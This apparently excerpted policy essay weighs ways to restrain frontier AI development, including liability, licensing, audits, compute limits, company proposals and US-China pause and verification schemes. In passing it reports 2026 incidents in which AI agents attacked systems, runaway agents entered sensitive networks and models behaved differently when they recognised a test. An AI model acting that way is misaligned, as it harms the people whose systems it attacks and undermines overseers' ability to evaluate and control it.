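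No insurer is likely to sell such a policy. All the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital in 2024, and a single AI accident could hit many policyholders at once. Insurers also have no record of past AI disasters to base a price on. The nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s, so Congress limited its liability. American reactor owners must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but their total liability for an accident is capped at about $16 billion unless Congress acts. Compulsory AI insurance with a similar cap could end up subsidizing the industry it was meant to restrain.

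The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If the careless practices in the example also carried a 20% chance of a lesser accident, charging the developer an extra $10 billion in damages for that accident would add the missing $2 billion of expected cost. The developer could afford that. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss, so if a hacked company lost $50 million, a court could usually add no more than about $450 million.

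The effect of liability also depends on when companies have to pay. Amodei wants them to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. Under this rule, a careful company would pay nothing for an accident, so it has little reason to delay a model unless courts would consider the haste itself careless. Strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was at fault, would also affect whether it builds the model at all. Some developers would abandon useful models for fear of lawsuits over accidents they couldn't have prevented.

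Amodei and thezvi agree that liability isn't enough by itself. It applies after the damage is done, and victims may not be able to prove which model caused their loss.

### Asking permission first

Licensing requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases a model. A company that sells an unapproved model to the public has almost no chance of escaping detection, because everyone can see that the model is on sale.

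In June 2026 Amodei proposed testing frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. Outsiders would examine each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release.

Requiring a licence only for release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. A licence for training would apply earlier, but officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. They could assess the developer's security and its previous model, then test the new one at stages during training.

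Regulators may not know enough to do this well. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but that the science could take decades to mature. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, recommended that companies adopt rough safety practices early and revise them often, and that policymakers encourage this. Amodei made a similar point about the laws of 2023 and 2024 before calling for binding rules. The argument was stronger before AI agents had attacked anyone, but it is still a good reason to put the testing methods in regulations that an agency can update instead of in a statute.

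A regulator that relies on a company's knowledge can be misled, as the FAA was over the Boeing 737 MAX. The agency had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the plane's certification work on its behalf, and two Boeing pilots misled it about the flight control software involved in both crashes. Flying on American airlines is still extremely safe, so an agency can learn a great deal over decades of accidents and inspections, but AI regulators would have to learn much faster.

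Licensing could also burden small developers. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $65 billion, but 10% for one earning $500 million. Anthropic's framework, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would never reach those levels, but a company catching up with the leaders would, and it would have to pay for compliance just as it became a serious competitor.

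Open-weight models are harder to regulate because nobody can recall them, so a regulator has to be stricter before they are released. That would deprive researchers and small businesses of some cheap models they can adapt, and leave more power with companies that sell closed ones. Exempting open models would let a developer avoid the law by publishing its weights. The best compromise is probably to apply the same danger threshold to open and closed models. Most open models would fall below it because they are less capable than the best closed ones.

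Developers may threaten to move abroad, but moving doesn't help much if the law covers everything sold in a market, as the EU's does. A company can still refuse to sell there. In 2024 Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation. Rules on training are easier to escape than rules on sales, because a company can train in one country and sell in another. Legislators could close this gap by making approval for sale depend on how the company trained the model.

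Leaving California would be expensive for AI developers because investors and skilled staff are there. The state attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the American total (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No large developer has left because of SB 53.

### Can audits raise the chance of being caught?

A mandatory independent audit would make a breach harder to hide. In the first example, it might raise the chance of being caught from 20% to 80%. The expected EU fine would then rise from $390 million to $1.56 billion, which is still too small to deter a breach. But a power to block the model would become a strong deterrent.

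California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, but its author left them out of SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The state returned to auditing in 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors.

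Auditors' incentives affect how accurately they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the local regulator to test a different system. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

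The same changes would suit AI, where developers usually choose their own evaluators. But the auditors in Gujarat measured smoke and waste water against a legal limit, whereas AI auditors have no agreed limit and no reliable way to measure. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. thezvi supports audits but doubts that they will have "teeth". He can't see how to specify a risk report that a company such as xAI or Meta couldn't easily manipulate.

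The law could start with facts that auditors can check, such as whether a company has cut a test environment off from the internet, who can copy its model weights, and whether it stopped a test when a monitor raised an alarm. Each of these would have mattered in the incidents of 2026.

### Taxing or limiting computing power

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, which are easier to count than dangerous abilities are to measure. Governments could tax large training runs or forbid runs above a certain size.

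A tax on computing makes a training run more expensive but doesn't forbid it. A 20% tax on $1 billion of computing costs $200 million, so a developer that expects a $3 billion profit before the tax would go ahead. The tax would have to reach 300% to stop it. A lower tax could still discourage less promising runs and raise money for safety research or people harmed by AI. It would also apply to safety work unless the law exempted that work, and an exemption would give companies a reason to label as much research as possible as safety work.

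A fixed limit on computing power is more reliable at first, but it weakens as developers learn to do more with less. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a training run within the limit could, after two years, match one that would have needed eight times as much computing power when the limit was set. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capabilities steady, and the lower limit would then restrict smaller companies too.

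For these reasons, computing power works better as a trigger for tests than as a measure of danger. SB 53 uses it this way, and Anthropic's framework would review its threshold every year and eventually replace it with one based on capabilities.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a federal law that would apply only to frontier companies. The Spanish-language news site Diario TI sets out its five principles:

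1. Companies assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models. Safety work is exempt, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
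5. Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The second and fifth principles go well beyond current American law because they let the government stop a company before it sells anything. They also rely on blocking instead of fines, and blocking is the stronger deterrent. But Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, which would determine whether the law ever stopped anyone.

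The waiting period is the most original part of the plan. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Suppose developing a new model takes six months with the newest model's help, and the work goes half as fast with the previous one. During a 90-day wait, researchers using the previous model would do a month and a half of work instead of three months, so the next model would take seven and a half months, or 25% longer. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would add only about 4%.

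The effect grows as AI does more of the research. If the newest model could produce its successor in one month, and the previous model worked a tenth as fast, a 90-day wait would stretch that month to about 3.7 months. A rule that burdens companies fairly little today would therefore slow them a lot if recursive self-improvement took off.

Companies could get around the wait by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, so that none counted as "much more capable". They could also describe research that made models more capable as safety work, and sometimes it would be both. Outsiders would find it hard to detect a breach, and being months ahead of a rival could be worth billions of dollars. Without evaluators and a heavy penalty, the wait would be one of the easiest rules in the plan to break.

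### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. They want the industry to limit how far AI can surpass people and to require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model does.

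The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed common limits a week earlier. He warned that as soon as 2027, AI could speed up its own development faster than researchers learn to monitor it (Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, the measure of text prediction that it has decided to publish. If a model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th word of a text with N words,

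perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. The measure takes little computation and improves smoothly as models get better, so regulators could tell when models were approaching a threshold.

Perplexity would still make a poor legal limit on its own. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could stay within the limit and still make its model far more capable through reinforcement learning. OpenAI also calculates its figures from its own internal code, which outsiders can't check.

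Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They give governments no specific role. Their plan therefore specifies neither the chance of being caught nor the penalty in the deterrence formula. It would also depend on an agreement between competitors, which carries antitrust risk.

The two proposals could still fit together. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability, and a law like his needs thresholds that all companies can calculate the same way.

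### Are the companies writing rules for themselves?

Critics say that Amodei's law would protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that only large developers could afford the lawyers such rules require, so they would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off.

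In his June essay, Amodei called for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which the second complaint leaves out. But he didn't explain how they would work, and the government's secret directive against Anthropic's models that month shows why they matter. A law could require regulators to publish their reasons for blocking a model and let the developer appeal quickly to a court.

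The first complaint is harder to dismiss. Revenue thresholds protect small companies but not a challenger growing into a large one. Incumbents know the technology best, so officials will ask them for advice. Officials who hope to work for these companies later may also be reluctant to offend them. But Anthropic would be among the first companies to face a block under Amodei's plan.

A company's lobbying is better evidence of what it wants than its chief executive's writing. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that an Anthropic draft bill that became known in October would have overridden state laws, whereas Amodei wrote in a November essay that states should be free to go further in most areas. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that Anthropic's lobbying aimed at minimal oversight, whatever it wrote in its essays. Anthropic may have changed its mind between October and November.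 Congress could find out by basing a bill on the essay instead of the draft and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

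## Can rival states agree to slow down, and check each other?

An American law can make every developer in the United States wait, but it can't stop developers in China. A government that slows only its own companies uses up their lead, and a rival may build the dangerous model anyway. If both governments slowed down, neither would fall behind. But each would suspect the other of carrying on in secret, and how much harm a secret project could do depends on how close the two countries are in AI development.

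### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes four to eight months in its scenarios. These figures are fairly similar, but outsiders can compare only the models that companies release. If American companies withhold stronger models than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger.

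The gap in chips is wider. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese developers can still stay within months of the frontier, partly because they also use American chips and partly because they learn from American research and models.

If the United States stopped, Chinese developers would have less and less to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and by copying a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Copying slows as the gap closes, so a leader six months ahead can stop for 12 months before the follower catches up. But Gan chose the copying rate to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that catching up would take 12 months. Without copying, the follower in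 the model catches up in six. A six-month American lead might therefore allow a pause of six to twelve months, after which China would have to stop too.

### When a moratorium is in a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that is far better than people at nearly all economically useful work) say each state would gain by breaking it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether a state would gain depends on how bad losing control of the AI would be.

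In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A loss of control subtracts C from both states' payoffs. Racing gives a state a better chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. A state that pauses carries no such risk.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing (W = 1), and C is 3. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. Their formulas give these payoffs.

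| Payoff to a state that | if its rival pauses | if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does best by copying the other, so this is a coordination game. For equal states, a mutual pause is stable when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B)) / 2(1 − s) − 1,

where s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85) and B measures the speed gained by racing (1.5 here). The threshold comes to about 1.6. Below it both states race. Above about 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does, and in between the outcome depends on trust.

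Both thresholds fall if losing matters less or if the states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence. With W at 0.7, a mutual pause becomes stable at 0.8.

An agreement to pause can be harder to keep when one state has a clear lead. Suppose one state would win 90% of races in which both made the same choice. The leader would pause once C passed about 1, even if its rival raced, but the follower would join the pause only if C were above 3.7. Between those values the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". At C = 3, two equal states could therefore keep an agreement that this unequal pair could not.

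The result depends most on how large leaders believe the risk is. The 15% figure is based on surveys of AI researchers. If a government thought racing brought the same speed but only a 1% risk, C would have to reach about 38 before a mutual pause was stable between equals. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of AI is rising, and cite the 2023 pause letter, American polls and the safety institutes that governments founded. Most of that evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety, and none of it shows what China's leaders believe.

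"Pausing" in the model is also milder than a real moratorium. A state that pauses can still win the race, and do so safely, whereas a years-long ban would leave both states without the prize. Roussel and colleagues admit that real states choose more than once, may disagree about the danger, and have leaders who must win elections. They also note that an agreement might be in both states' interest and still fail because neither can check that the other is complying. Two of the researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

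### Why an agreement may run out of time

Checking an agreement may get harder the longer it lasts. The AI Futures Project has proposed a "Plan A", in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Gan examines whether such a pause could hold.

Both countries freeze their AI capabilities but keep installing chips, so computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating in the second year has far more chips than one that starts on the first day, so it needs less time to overtake the frozen leader. The leader then has less time to notice and restart its own programme.

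In Gan's main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. Cheating is worth 3.2 if the other country doesn't find out in time, and 1 if it does, because the race resumes. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32%. Monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to detect cheating faster, which costs more.

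| Month of the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost of the inspections passes 1.5 at month 18.9, and after that the countries would rather race than pay for them. Other assumptions give very different dates.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
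|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| Restarting after an alarm takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never holds |
| The leader would get 55% of the control after a race, not half | 10.8 |

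The last two rows imply that export controls may make an agreement easier to check but harder to reach. A follower with fewer chips takes longer to catch up, so cheating is easier to respond to. But a follower that expects to do badly in a race also gains less from avoiding one, so it has more reason to cheat.

The agreement can hold with a 32% chance of catching a cheat, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times out of three. To catch 90% of cheats in time from the first day, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains.

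Gan acknowledges that the payoffs are illustrative and that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. The game covers one round of decisions, though repeated renewals could make cooperation easier and false alarms could make it harder. It also treats a country as having lost once a rival passes its frozen models. But in the same simulation, a leader would still finish first if it waited out a 36-month pause after the follower cheated on the first day.

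Greater danger doesn't always make an agreement easier to sustain, either. The main example assumes milder risks than the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. When the risk is that high, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to restart isn't credible at first. The agreement can hold only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, to month 10.4.

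The simulated benefit of pausing also depends on a large assumption, that the first country to finish can protect everyone from the other's AI. If it can, a 24-month joint pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%; otherwise, the risk after the same pause is 79%.

The pause has a time limit because both countries keep installing chips during it. I think the most useful lesson is that a treaty that also froze the number of chips would remove this limit, though it would restrict how many customers existing models could serve.

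### What inspectors could check

In Plan A, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count its chips and audit its data centres, and developers may train models only in audited centres. No international body does any of this today, but parts of such a system exist.

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few factories, so inspectors could record them before they are shipped. Inspectors would miss chips already in circulation, as well as chips made in China unless China let inspectors into its factories. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. A count of the chips inside a country also misses those its companies rent abroad. In mid-November, according to AsiaOne, the US Commerce Department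 restricted chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. No international register of chips exists, though Nvidia has built optional software that can estimate a chip's location.

Anyone with satellite images can already watch large data centres, because their cooling equipment and power lines are hard to hide. Epoch AI publishes estimates of the centres' size based on such images and building permits. But a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that serves customers. Small sites are even harder to spot, because 10,000 chips need about 14 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, and many data centres use that much power.

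Inspectors would have to look inside the chips to find out what they are doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to see whether the records matched. This would miss a run on undeclared chips. It might also struggle with reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers. Engineers have tested pieces of such a system, but no government uses one. The closest existing practice is METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but those companies chose their inspector, and neither is being inspected by a foreign government.

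Foreign inspectors could also learn things that help their own country steal a model or attack a data centre. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. His monitoring costs do not include this risk.

Insiders can reveal what satellites and chip counts miss. California protects some employees who report dangers to the authorities, but an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret government project could be charged with espionage in either country. A small, carefully chosen team might also keep quiet for years. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for well over a decade before Pasechnik defected, and states in an AI agreement might have only months to react.

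None of these methods is reliable alone, but a state that cheats has to evade all of them. Three independent methods that each had a 15% chance of exposing a secret project in time would together have a 39% chance, enough to make cheating not worthwhile in Gan's main example. But governments would need to build and test the system before the pause began.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that can't agree might still restrain each other with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that ruin a training run, and in the extreme case bomb the data centre. Since every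 state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat already exists, and want governments to make it more stable by spelling out how they would escalate and building data centres away from cities.

The idea has an advantage over a treaty because it doesn't require trust or foreign inspectors. Successful sabotage also stops the dangerous race, whereas in Gan's model the victim of cheating punishes the cheater by joining it.

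Its critics argue that it would work less well than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and nobody has defined the point at which a project becomes a bid for dominance. A government might therefore strike too late, or strike a harmless project. Sabotage may only delay a project, since the engineers keep their knowledge and can move to better protected or scattered sites. A nuclear-armed country could also retaliate if its data centre burned down.

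Sabotage depends on the same information as a treaty. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats after two years overtakes the leader in less than six months. A rival that took four months to notice the cheating and two more to prepare an attack would be too late. Gan also cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's (2025) point that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary.

Accidents make the threat of sabotage more dangerous. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks what would happen if runaway agents like OpenAI's entered sensitive American or Chinese systems. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that it hadn't ordered an attack. If both sides expected sabotage, they would be more likely to assume the intrusion was deliberate.

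### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to address that last problem. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

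Neither statement defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. He says they would then have to agree on when to tell each other and give that job to technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

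Early in November Bessent set a somewhat wider agenda. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. That could eventually help with verification, because countries need to agree on how to measure a model before they can agree on a limit.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. This is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. The new agreement also limits only how armies use AI, so developers remain free to make it more capable.

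Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about the guardrails or when the two countries would negotiate them. When asked what minimal safeguards would involve, Trump said the two leaders had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters.

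The governments scheduled the next formal session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. Any results from that session have not been widely reported. November's public outcome is therefore a principle about weapons and a promise of guardrails.

Washington's position on slowing down is contradictory. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that on the day he met Xi, Trump told other leaders he opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI. Bessent wants American labs to keep their lead, and says competition doesn't affect the agreement on military use.

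Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But he also promotes open-source AI and offers to help developing countries build their own. He has called for more countries to share AI, which doesn't necessarily mean developing it more slowly.

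The talks could also end for reasons unrelated to AI. They are part of a trade process, and the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Would China refuse?

Skeptics of an agreement point first to China's position in the race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that the modest results of September may be about as much as the relationship can bear. A country in that position has little reason to accept a freeze that leaves it second. Chinese companies also seem intent on competing. Roussel and colleagues mention Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan in 2025 to build superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Chan calls an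 arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

Others reply that nobody has tested this. Neither government is known to have offered the other a limit on how capable its models may become, and the American government says it doesn't want one. China signed the declaration on AI risks at Britain's 2023 summit. Roussel and colleagues describe work by Katzke and Futerman (2025), who see the race as a problem of trust in which the only sound strategy is for both sides to hold back. If they are right, a state that never makes an offer can wrongly conclude that its rival is racing out of ambition rather than fear.

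Whether China agrees also depends on the terms it is offered. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. This looks prudent from Washington, because the fewer chips China has, the more time the United States would have to respond to cheating. But China could see it as a request to stop while it is behind and remain behind.

The evidence supports the sceptics on a full moratorium, which would require China to accept second place and both countries to accept a kind of inspection that neither has ever allowed. There is much less evidence on smaller steps. The United States could propose that both countries declare their largest data centres, which are already visible by satellite. Neither country would have to give up its lead or reveal a model, so a refusal would be informative, and an acceptance would give inspectors an initial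 list of sites.
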